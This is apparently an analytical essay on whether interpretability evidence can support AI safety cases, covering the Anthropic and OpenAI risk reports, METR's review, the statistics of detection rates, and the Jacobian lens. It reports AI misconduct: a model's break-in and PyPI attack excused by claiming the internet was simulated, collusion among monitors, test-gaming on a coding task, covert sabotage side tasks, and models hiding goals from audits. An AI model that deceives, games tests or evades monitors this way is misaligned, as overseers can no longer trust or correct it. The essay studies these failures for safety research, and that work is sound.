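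Anthropic, which published the strongest case for using NLAs in a real investigation, also trained Mythos 5, built the NLAs and judged how useful they were. These roles could have led it to exaggerate, but it ranked NLAs below older methods, writing that it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers the most because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The ranking is candid, but odd given how badly the written reasoning had misled the company in July.

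METR has agreed to investigate the break-ins independently, with wide access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Anthropic has published the full transcript of the PyPI attack, so anyone can count the excuses in it. But checking the 44 signs that Mythos 5 internally represented the internet as real would require access to the model's activations and the NLA used to read them.

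## Safety cases and risk reports

An audit can succeed by finding one problem, but a developer that wants to release a model has the harder task of arguing that no serious problem exists or that its safeguards would contain one. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power make this kind of argument in a safety case. A safety case consists of claims about what is safe, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

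Suppose a company wants to let a model write code for its internal systems. A much simplified safety case might look like this:

- Main claim: letting the model write this code will not lead to a catastrophe.
  - Claim A: the model has no hidden goal that would lead it to sabotage the code.
    - Evidence: it sabotaged nothing in 1,000 simulated tasks.
    - Argument: the simulations are a good guide to real work, because the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test.
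    - Evidence for that argument: its behaviour stayed the same when researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested.
    - Further evidence: interpretability researchers examined the model for three weeks and found nothing suspicious.
  - Claim B: if the model did attempt sabotage, monitors would catch it in time.

Two of these items come from the model's internals, but only the suppression experiment is essential to the argument. Without it, the 1,000 clean results might show only that the model recognised the tests. The three-week search supports claim A, but removing it would only slightly reduce confidence in the conclusion. Whether an item is essential depends on the rest of the case as well as on the quality of the evidence. If the company could show in some other way that the model can't recognise its tests, the suppression experiment would no longer be essential.

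### The 2027 goal and the safety roadmap

The best-known promise that interpretability would support such arguments is in Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that a model's outward behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether it is deceitful, and compared relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wanted something like a brain scan, with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He thought such scans would likely become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

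People sometimes confuse two forecasts in the essay. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems". Amodei's own bet was that a true "MRI for AI" would arrive within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

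In December 2026 the 2027 goal still looks distant. Agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) found a planted objective in at most 15 per cent of runs, and the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the model's most concerning behaviours. The goal is also hard to assess, because nobody has a full list of any real model's problems.

Anthropic's more formal commitments are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it introduced in February 2026 with a rewritten version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the roadmap as a public list of "ambitious but achievable" goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had met two of these goals. It had launched moonshot research projects, which GovAI describes as attempts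 to reach unprecedented levels of security, and finished an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Neither goal concerns interpretability, and as of late May the company's log of policy updates listed no interpretability goal as met.

### What Anthropic's risk reports rest on

Anthropic began publishing arguments of this kind before its policy required them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". They described the report as practice for future obligations. In early 2026, the policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it,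 but wrote a sabotage report anyway because it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that the model had.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, shows most fully where interpretability fits. Its argument about sabotage by Opus 4.6 has four main claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | Evidence from internals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce a dangerous, consistently pursued goal | Earlier models in wide use gave no warning signs; small changes to training did not readily produce subtle misalignment | Limited white-box work on earlier models |
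| Anthropic's assessment found no such goal | Simulated scenarios, monitoring of real use, outside testing | Interpretability investigations |
| The model could not have hidden such a goal | Frequent mistakes, weak performance at covert sabotage, auditing exercises | Suppression of evaluation awareness; an open-ended search |
| The model can't plan complex sabotage without visible reasoning | Tests in which researchers monitored or removed its written reasoning | None |

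Anthropic says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a verdict from them. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people. It relies on several kinds of evidence that point the same way.

Much of that evidence concerns what the model can't do. When researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one, it succeeded 18 per cent of the time with monitored reasoning and 16 per cent without reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not strong evidence, because it had no human scores for comparison and did not fine-tune the model to find out whether it could do better. A separate test measured whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. Anthropic had no confidence in the results because the model made so little effort.

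Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on the open-ended search, working partly by hand and partly with AI agents. Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that the search would have caught a misaligned goal that was active in many kinds of situations, but does not think it would have caught one that appears only in situations the researchers did not examine. No published detection rate supports the judgment of "likely", so the search should count as supporting evidence.

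Suppressing evaluation awareness more plausibly matters to the case for a model's safety. Anthropic says the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. It ran most of what it calls its "load-bearing evaluations" both with and without steering vectors meant to suppress that recognition. But it also made its tests more realistic, for example by using the actual instructions and tools that its staff give Claude, and it monitored the model in real use. The case would therefore be weaker without the steering results, but it would still hold.

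#### The August report

By August the argument had grown to eight claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal one that Anthropic calls Model 2. The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. It divides risk into three sources $k$, which are known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Each contributes the product of three quantities:

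$$R = \sum_k P_k \, H_k \, U_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that the misalignment exists, $H_k$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_k$ is the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent.

Interpretability could matter most for unknown pervasive misalignment. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm, and thezvi doubts even that, since undetected misalignment is unlikely to have been mitigated. The case therefore depends heavily on a low $P$. Anthropic rates this kind of misalignment "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on its own. Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent. But two of them, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones, could both be wrong if Claude models are better at recognising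 tests than Anthropic believes. Good white-box evidence would help because it could fail for different reasons.

Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a computation that a reasonable person with full understanding would object to, and suggests that such understanding might require interpretability tools that don't yet exist. The company thus describes the danger as something inside the model, but relies mostly on evidence from outside the model to argue that the danger is absent.

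Anthropic claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning about a complex plan without writing it down, and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. The evidence is that the models do badly on tests of these abilities. thezvi points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise the tests and hide its abilities, although he finds some reassurance in evidence from NLAs. Here, too, the white-box evidence supports an argument about capability rather than replacing it.

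Anthropic thought its claims implied a very low risk but rated it "low" because of increased uncertainty. In February it had rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

#### METR's review

In October METR published its own assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

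If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the conclusion did not depend on interpretability or on most of the other evidence about the models' goals. An argument from limited capabilities also has to be made again for each new model, and it gets harder to make as models improve.

The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not examine activations or rerun a white-box analysis. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. When METR (2026) earlier reviewed the February sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it received other material along with the unredacted report. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a section on outside reviewers' access, which will determine how far they can check claims about a model's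 internals.

#### How OpenAI measures alignment

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, lists three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which people or AI systems try to provoke misbehaviour. Interpretability is not listed as an approach, but monitoring can still include white-box evidence, because activation probes are the first layer of OpenAI's internal system for watching its agents. In a safety case, those probes would support the claim that the company would catch misbehaviour, but would do little to support the claim that a model has no hidden goal.

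That may change with outside help. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, lists Goodfire among four organisations that will independently evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, which is more important for checking white-box claims than for checking most others. Because Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability, OpenAI's rules on disclosing conflicts of interest will matter.

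### What a clean result is worth

When a search finds nothing, the model may be fine or the search may have missed the problem. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model is misaligned, and let $d$ be the probability that the search would find the misalignment if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of misalignment after a clean result is

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

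The table applies this to a model with a 10 per cent prior probability of being misaligned. The figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the right prior for a real model.

| Chance that the search would find the problem | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

A detection rate of 15 per cent, the highest achieved with NLAs in the auditing game, therefore adds very little support to a safety case.

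Repeating the search helps only if the misses are independent. Ten independent searches, each with a 15 per cent chance of detecting a hidden goal, would reduce the probability that one exists to 2.1 per cent. But if the tool cannot detect half of all hidden goals, perhaps because the model cannot put them into words, no number of searches could bring the probability below 5.3 per cent.

False alarms hardly affect the value of a clean result. If the 90 per cent detector also flagged 5 per cent of harmless models, the probability after a clean result would rise only from 1.1 to 1.2 per cent. But false alarms do affect how a developer interprets a flag, since a third of the flagged models in this example would be harmless. A company under pressure to release a model could easily convince itself that its flagged model was one of the harmless ones, and overriding flags in this way would bring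 the effective detection rate below 90 per cent.

### What a detector has to prove first

These calculations assume that somebody knows $d$. To measure it for a deception detector, researchers need cases where they are sure a model was deceiving someone and cases where they are sure it was not. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field lacks such examples and faces several obstacles to collecting them. They consider the proposed workarounds useful but insufficient on their own.

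The Mythos 5 break-in illustrates the problem. The model said that the internet was simulated, and it remains unclear how much it doubted this. If a lie detector had flagged nothing, researchers could not have told whether the detector had missed a lie or the model had convinced itself.

Researchers can be certain which of a model's statements are lies if they train it to deceive. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a model that works the word "incidentally" into its answers to physics questions. It falsely denies having a hidden goal, even when the questioner threatens it with decommissioning, but confesses when given a password. Nobody knows whether a model trained to deny a harmless quirk does the same thing internally as a model that conceals its own aims, so a detector might catch the first and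 miss the second. A lie detector would also miss a model that misled people using only true statements.

The number of test cases also matters. A detector with a true detection rate of $d$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $d^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at least 90 per cent, researchers would need 29 consecutive successes. To be equally confident that it is at least 99 per cent, they would need 299. The cases would also have to differ from one another, because 299 versions of the same planted flaw are closer to one independent test than to 299.

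Published exercises are far smaller. Anthropic's February report describes an automated audit that identified 7 of 10 models with unusual behaviours written into their instructions. With so few models, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. One of the three models it missed quietly underperformed at research, which is directly relevant to the sabotage the report considers. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of two harmless ones. That is encouraging, but the three sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, and a method that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still clear both harmless ones a quarter of the time. Both exercises tested audits of behaviour, so they give no detection rate for the interpretability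 search.

A detector must also work on models that its developers did not use to build or test it. If a detector catches 90 per cent of deceptive models in tests but has an even chance of failing completely on a new model, its effective detection rate on that model is 45 per cent. A clean result would then lower a 10 per cent probability of deception to only 5.8 per cent, rather than 1.1 per cent. Anthropic ran its exercises on weaker models than Opus 4.6 and had not fully repeated them on its most capable ones. The problem is worse for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and NLAs, because researchers have to train a new one for each new model, so the measured error rate comes from a different tool as well as a different model.

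Only a fairly complete account of a model could show that it contains nothing dangerous, as a safety case needs to do. Circuit analysis aims for such an account, but Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, and researchers using SAEs had found about 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, at most 3 per cent of that number. Representation engineering doesn't need a complete account, but it can rule out only what researchers have thought to name. It has still come closer than circuit analysis to a working role in risk reports, because steering against evaluation awareness makes other evidence more trustworthy without having to prove that anything is absent.

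### Whether the standard is too strict

No interpretability method can currently show all of this, and a test that every method fails arguably can't distinguish good research from bad. Behavioural audits don't meet the standard either, but Anthropic still uses them as part of a case that combines many imperfect sources of evidence. Requiring interpretability to rule out deception on its own would hold it to a standard that nobody applies to the other evidence.

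The case for the strict test is that the field's supporters offered assurance. Amodei promised a way to see what behaviour can't reveal, not just one more imperfect source of evidence. FAR.AI's researchers make a related argument that without reliable lie detection, it is very hard to see a path to high confidence in a model's alignment. They accept that, in principle, a developer could instead test every high-risk situation the model might encounter while ruling out evaluation awareness, or build controls strong enough to contain a misaligned model, but they regard both as very difficult.

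They also doubt that black-box monitors can fill the gap. They trained a version of Gemma 3 27B to collude with itself. As a monitor, it correctly judged other models' dangerous answers about biological weapons to be unsafe but called its own perfectly safe, even though the transcripts didn't state which model had written them. In another demonstration, a model cheated on a programming problem by returning the one answer that the test checked for, then defended this at length. Llama 3.1 8B approved the solution despite an explicit warning about that kind of cheating. These examples show what could go wrong rather than how often it does, because the researchers built the collusion in deliberately and a small monitor is easy to fool. They favour white-box methods but still write that "the research is not there yet" for using lie detectors to train models as well as to monitor them.

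I think interpretability evidence in a safety case should have to meet the strict test when it supports a claim of absence, but not in every role. A developer who cites a clean search as a reason to believe that a model has no hidden goal should report the search's detection rate. A developer who uses steering to check whether a model behaves well only in tests can provide less, such as a comparison with random vectors and evidence that the steering suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The strict test will matter more as the argument from limited capabilities weakens. Before that happens, developers could state what detection rate, on which unfamiliar models, would allow a clean search to replace that argument.

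## Scientific findings without an immediate use

Some interpretability findings about language models matter for safety even though no monitor or audit depends on them yet. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, rely on the claim that its models can't plan complex sabotage without writing down their reasoning, so it is important to know how much a model can plan silently.

A finding deserves credit if it leads to a surprising prediction that comes true when researchers change the model's activations, since many explanations could fit the data already collected. The finding should also hold in other models, and people outside the field should be able to understand and dispute it. For example, a poet could dispute the claim that a model picks its rhyme before it writes the line, but few people could dispute a claim about which features connect to which.

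### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected Claude to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "green". The same kind of intervention at other positions had no effect.

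Other groups have tested this on open models, with mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses much simpler techniques than attribution graphs and describes planning circuits similar to those in Haiku. Steering activations changed the rhyme in many models. Ma and Rui reached a more cautious conclusion in *Where's the Plan?*, which studies the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with ones from another run, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Steering can push activations beyond their usual range, so it may change the rhyme at a point the model doesn't normally use.

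The answer also depends on what counts as planning. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* requires the plan for a word to influence both whether that word appears and which words lead up to it. A model planning to write "accountant", for example, has to write "an" before it rather than "a". Some models pass this test in simple cases. When writing couplets, models often pick a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead, so shaping a whole line around the rhyme seems to be rarer than choosing it in advance.

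### Known and unknown names

Haiku also has features that make it decline to answer, and Lindsey and colleagues found that these are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress them, so Haiku answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, Haiku claimed that Batkin played chess.

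This suggests that models sometimes hallucinate because a name is familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model doesn't know the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for known and unknown entities mentioned earlier had similar effects in Google's Gemma models, so the finding does not depend on one model or one tool. The finding is also easy to explain to someone who doesn't know what a feature is.

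### Limited introspection

Models often describe their own thoughts, but they may only be imitating how people talk. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, tests this with concept injection. Researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to the model's activations and ask whether the model notices an injected thought. They can check the answer because they chose the concept.

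Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models tested, detected and named a concept injected into its activations in only about 20 per cent of trials, even at the most effective layer and strength. In successful trials the model reported an unusual thought before naming the concept, so the injection did more than make it likely to say the word, and the model could not have inferred the injection from its own text. The result shows that some reports reflect internal states, but a developer could not use the method to find out whether a model has a hidden goal, because the model did not report most of the injected concepts.

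### The Jacobian lens

In mid-2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It argues that a small part of a model's activations contains the concepts the model can report and reason with, while most processing happens elsewhere. The method behind it, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words:

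1. The researchers run a prompt through the model and choose an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A tiny change to it would shift the final-layer activations at that token and at later ones. A table called the Jacobian records how much each number at the end would move for a small change in each number in the middle.
2. They average these tables over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of tokens in which $s$ is the same token as $t$ or a later one. If $h_{L,s}$ is the final-layer activation at token $s$, the average is:

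$$J_\ell = \text{mean}_{s \geq t}\left(\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right)$$

3. To read a new activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, which estimates what it would usually contribute to the final layer.
4. They then apply the model's own last step. This normalises the result and multiplies it by $W_U$, the table that converts a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

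$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a concept's general tendency to produce a word with the concept's role in that prompt. The averaging in step 2 keeps mostly the general tendency.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, there is no normalisation, and $W_U$ scores "web" by the first number and "spider" by the second. An older method called the logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to the activation, so it ranks "web" first for $(2, 1)$. If the later layers swap the two numbers, $J_\ell$ converts the activation to $(1, 2)$, and $W_U$ then ranks "spider" first. The logit lens works fairly well near the end of a model, where few layers remain to change the activation, and less well earlier.

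Each word has its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the vectors that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

#### What the lens found

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether Claude uses it, the researchers swap the activation's values along the directions for "spider" and "ant". If the values are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", they set "spider" to 0.5 and "ant" to 3 and change nothing else. Claude then answers 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps to randomly chosen alternatives produced the answer that fits the alternative 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. Earlier work on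 the Dallas circuit had found this kind of two-step recall in an older Claude model by a different method.

Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that Claude uses the step to compute the answer. If the "ant" direction already contained some of "6", the first swap would have inserted the answer directly, and both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

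One experiment used short Spanish passages that never name their language. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's activations while it read a question about the passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
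| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Claude evidently represents the language in more than one way, and writing Spanish doesn't depend on the representation it reports. The pattern held across eight passages. The lens is designed to find directions that affect words, so its success at changing what a model says is partly built in. But its design doesn't guarantee that some tasks will change while others that need the same information stay the same.

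The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations, but it had a large effect on Claude's answers. The researchers split their representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part, which contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, brought the new concept into Claude's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part.

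With the strongest J-space directions removed, Claude could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but in the strongest version of the experiment its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it could write out its working. This supports the idea that the model uses written reasoning to do work it would otherwise have to do silently. It doesn't show how complex a silent plan could be, which anyone making a safety case would need to know.

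#### Replication and outside criticism

Neel Nanda and two researchers he supervises repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the translation results and found weaker versions of some other results. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because Qwen is less capable or because of mistakes in the setup. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the researchers could not conclude from those questions that Qwen uses the intermediate step. Nanda was still convinced that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it.

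Other researchers soon adopted the lens. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) applies it to collusion between AI agents, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to interpret directions connected with a chatbot's character. Adoption alone doesn't confirm the original claims. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a stricter design, testing whether the lens can predict a specially trained model's behaviour. It uses layers from the range Gurnee and colleagues had identified, rather than choosing layers with the study's own labels.

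In neuroscience, "global workspace" refers to a shared store that many specialised brain processes can read. According to the theory, information becomes available for reasoning and speech when it enters the store. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discuss the result in *A commentary on "Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models"* (2026).

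Borrowing the term "workspace" from neuroscience lets people outside interpretability judge the claim but also exposes it to new objections. In the brain, separate modules feed the workspace, and signals travel in loops. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate modules in Claude, and information moves through its layers in one direction for each token. The experiments are better evidence that Claude has a small set of widely used representations than that the full comparison with the brain holds.

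### Were the findings needed for the tools?

Supporters of basic research can point to tools that grew out of earlier findings. How much credit the findings deserve depends on whether engineers would have built the tools without them.

Engineers could have built probes by trial and error, without knowing that models represent many concepts as directions. That discovery mattered more for steering vectors, because few people would think of adding the average difference between two sets of activations to a model's activations unless they suspected that concepts behave like directions. Researchers working on image generators had that idea years before anyone steered a chatbot, so the credit goes partly to work outside language-model interpretability. Testing the idea also took little theory, since the first successful steering vector was evidence for it.

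In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped Anthropic notice that the model was getting better at recognising tests. But the model also sometimes said that it suspected a test, so even without SAEs, auditors would probably have thought of suppressing that recognition. The finding that activations break down into features has not made SAEs reliably useful in blinded audits.

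The Jacobian lens may become an audit tool sooner. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" in the model that Anthropic had trained to please its reward model, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code. In tests with an auditing agent, the lens did somewhat better than SAEs and about as well as natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in some settings, but much worse at finding reward hacking. The comparison is noisy because it relied partly on NLAs to establish the right answers. The lens takes far less compute to build, since about ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000.

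An auditor can use these lists of words without believing anything about a global workspace. Gurnee and colleagues report that even the logit lens captures much of the same structure. But one technique did come directly from the theory. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say something different in a hypothetical continuation should change how it thinks now. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without the interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly.

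Other theories could also predict this, since almost any training on ethical statements might improve behaviour. But the training also put words such as "honest" and "integrity" into the J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This is the clearest case here of a finding that led to a method, though developers would still need to compare the method with simply training the model on good behaviour.

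### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Some discoveries have value without any safety use. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for concepts that people might not know. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four improved at solving such positions.

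The evidence came from four players outside interpretability, who could judge the result as chess. Four is a very small sample, and improving on selected positions doesn't show that they would win more games. Still, the study achieved one of the field's stated aims, which is to extract knowledge that a model has and people lack. It counts as a scientific success even if nobody ever uses the method to make AI safer.

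### Explanations that did not hold up

The field's history gives reasons to be strict. Nick Cammarata now says that he and Chris Olah misread the circuit they used in 2020 to introduce superposition. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata has since concluded that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons. It was the only example they showed, and he knows of no other published example. It had convinced many people for six years, and checking early whether later neurons used the combination could have exposed the problem.

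SAE features have also disappointed people who examined them closely. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that different teams mapping the same model got different results, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. The passages that activate a feature most strongly are often the easiest to describe, so a label based on them can make the feature look more precise than it is.

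SAEs also leave out a lot of what a model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, measured this by replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicted text. He estimated that inserting a leading SAE at just one layer usually made a model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute.

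Small increases in prediction error can hide a loss of this size. In a standard scaling law, the error $L$ falls towards a floor $E$ as training compute $C$ grows:

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.15$, and an SAE raises a model's error from 0.5 to 0.7 above the floor. The model then performs like one trained with $(0.5/0.7)^{1/0.15}$, or about 11 per cent, of the compute. Such conversions are rough because, as Nanda noted, the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find. Bushnaq's estimate dates from 2024, and SAEs have changed since then. But a circuit built from SAE features may need reconstructions at several layers, which can make the errors worse.

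Even good explanations cover only part of a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues replaced countries, animals, months and numbers in simple questions, for example swapping France for China in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may use the wrong directions for them. The lens also finds little readable content in the first third of the model and, in its basic form, misses concepts that take more than one token to name.

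### Whether neurons are already readable

Cammarata's October essay argues that these difficulties have made the field too pessimistic. He thinks that most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs began with one job, and that the others branched off from it. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the end result would find the combination arbitrary.

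He also tested the idea that lack of space forces networks to store unrelated concepts together. He trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, instead of random mixtures of concepts.

The technical evidence on language models comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026). They found that neurons are sparse, and that short descriptions can explain them and help predict when they will fire. In one Qwen model, they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 active-expert neurons in each layer for each token, leaving one always-active part of the network untouched, and the prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent.

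*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two Anthropic researchers, provides partial support. It examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so reading individual neurons only partly explains how the model recalls a fact.

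inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. Allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error, the share of neurons that a Gemma 3 model needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The number of neurons, however, rose about twentyfold. Larger models are sparser by Tigges and colleagues' measure, but a person trying to follow one prediction has far more to read.

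Other sceptics object to generalising from neurons to whole models. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

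Hilton's and Cammarata's percentages can both be reasonable, because Cammarata is estimating how many neurons have a recognisable job, while Hilton is talking about how the whole system works. Someone could know what each neuron does without understanding how they work together. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

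It is also unclear where the descriptions will hold. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to leading laboratories' models, whose architectures are secret, though much of the work may transfer. According to the post, researchers also hoped to use interpretability to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text could fail in those situations. A convincing test would be to use the descriptions to predict an unexpected behaviour in a new model before anyone had observed it.

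### How long to wait for a use

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should keep trying to understand networks fully, even though other approaches offer quicker results, because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. It points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model. Potts also warns against giving up on whole areas of research, despite his doubts about Cammarata's essay. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he writes that he has seen too many ideas come in and out of favour to dismiss any outright, and he recommends judging each claim separately.

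Ngo argued that nobody can foresee which discoveries will be useful. If so, nobody can say that a programme has failed, because its supporters can always ask for more time. The conditions for crediting a finding solve only part of this problem, because they can show that an explanation is false, as they did with the car circuit, but not that a true one will never be useful.

The value of waiting also depends on how much time there is. Suppose a finding has a 10 per cent chance each year of leading to a useful safety tool. The chance that it does so within $T$ years is

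$$P = 1 - 0.9^T$$

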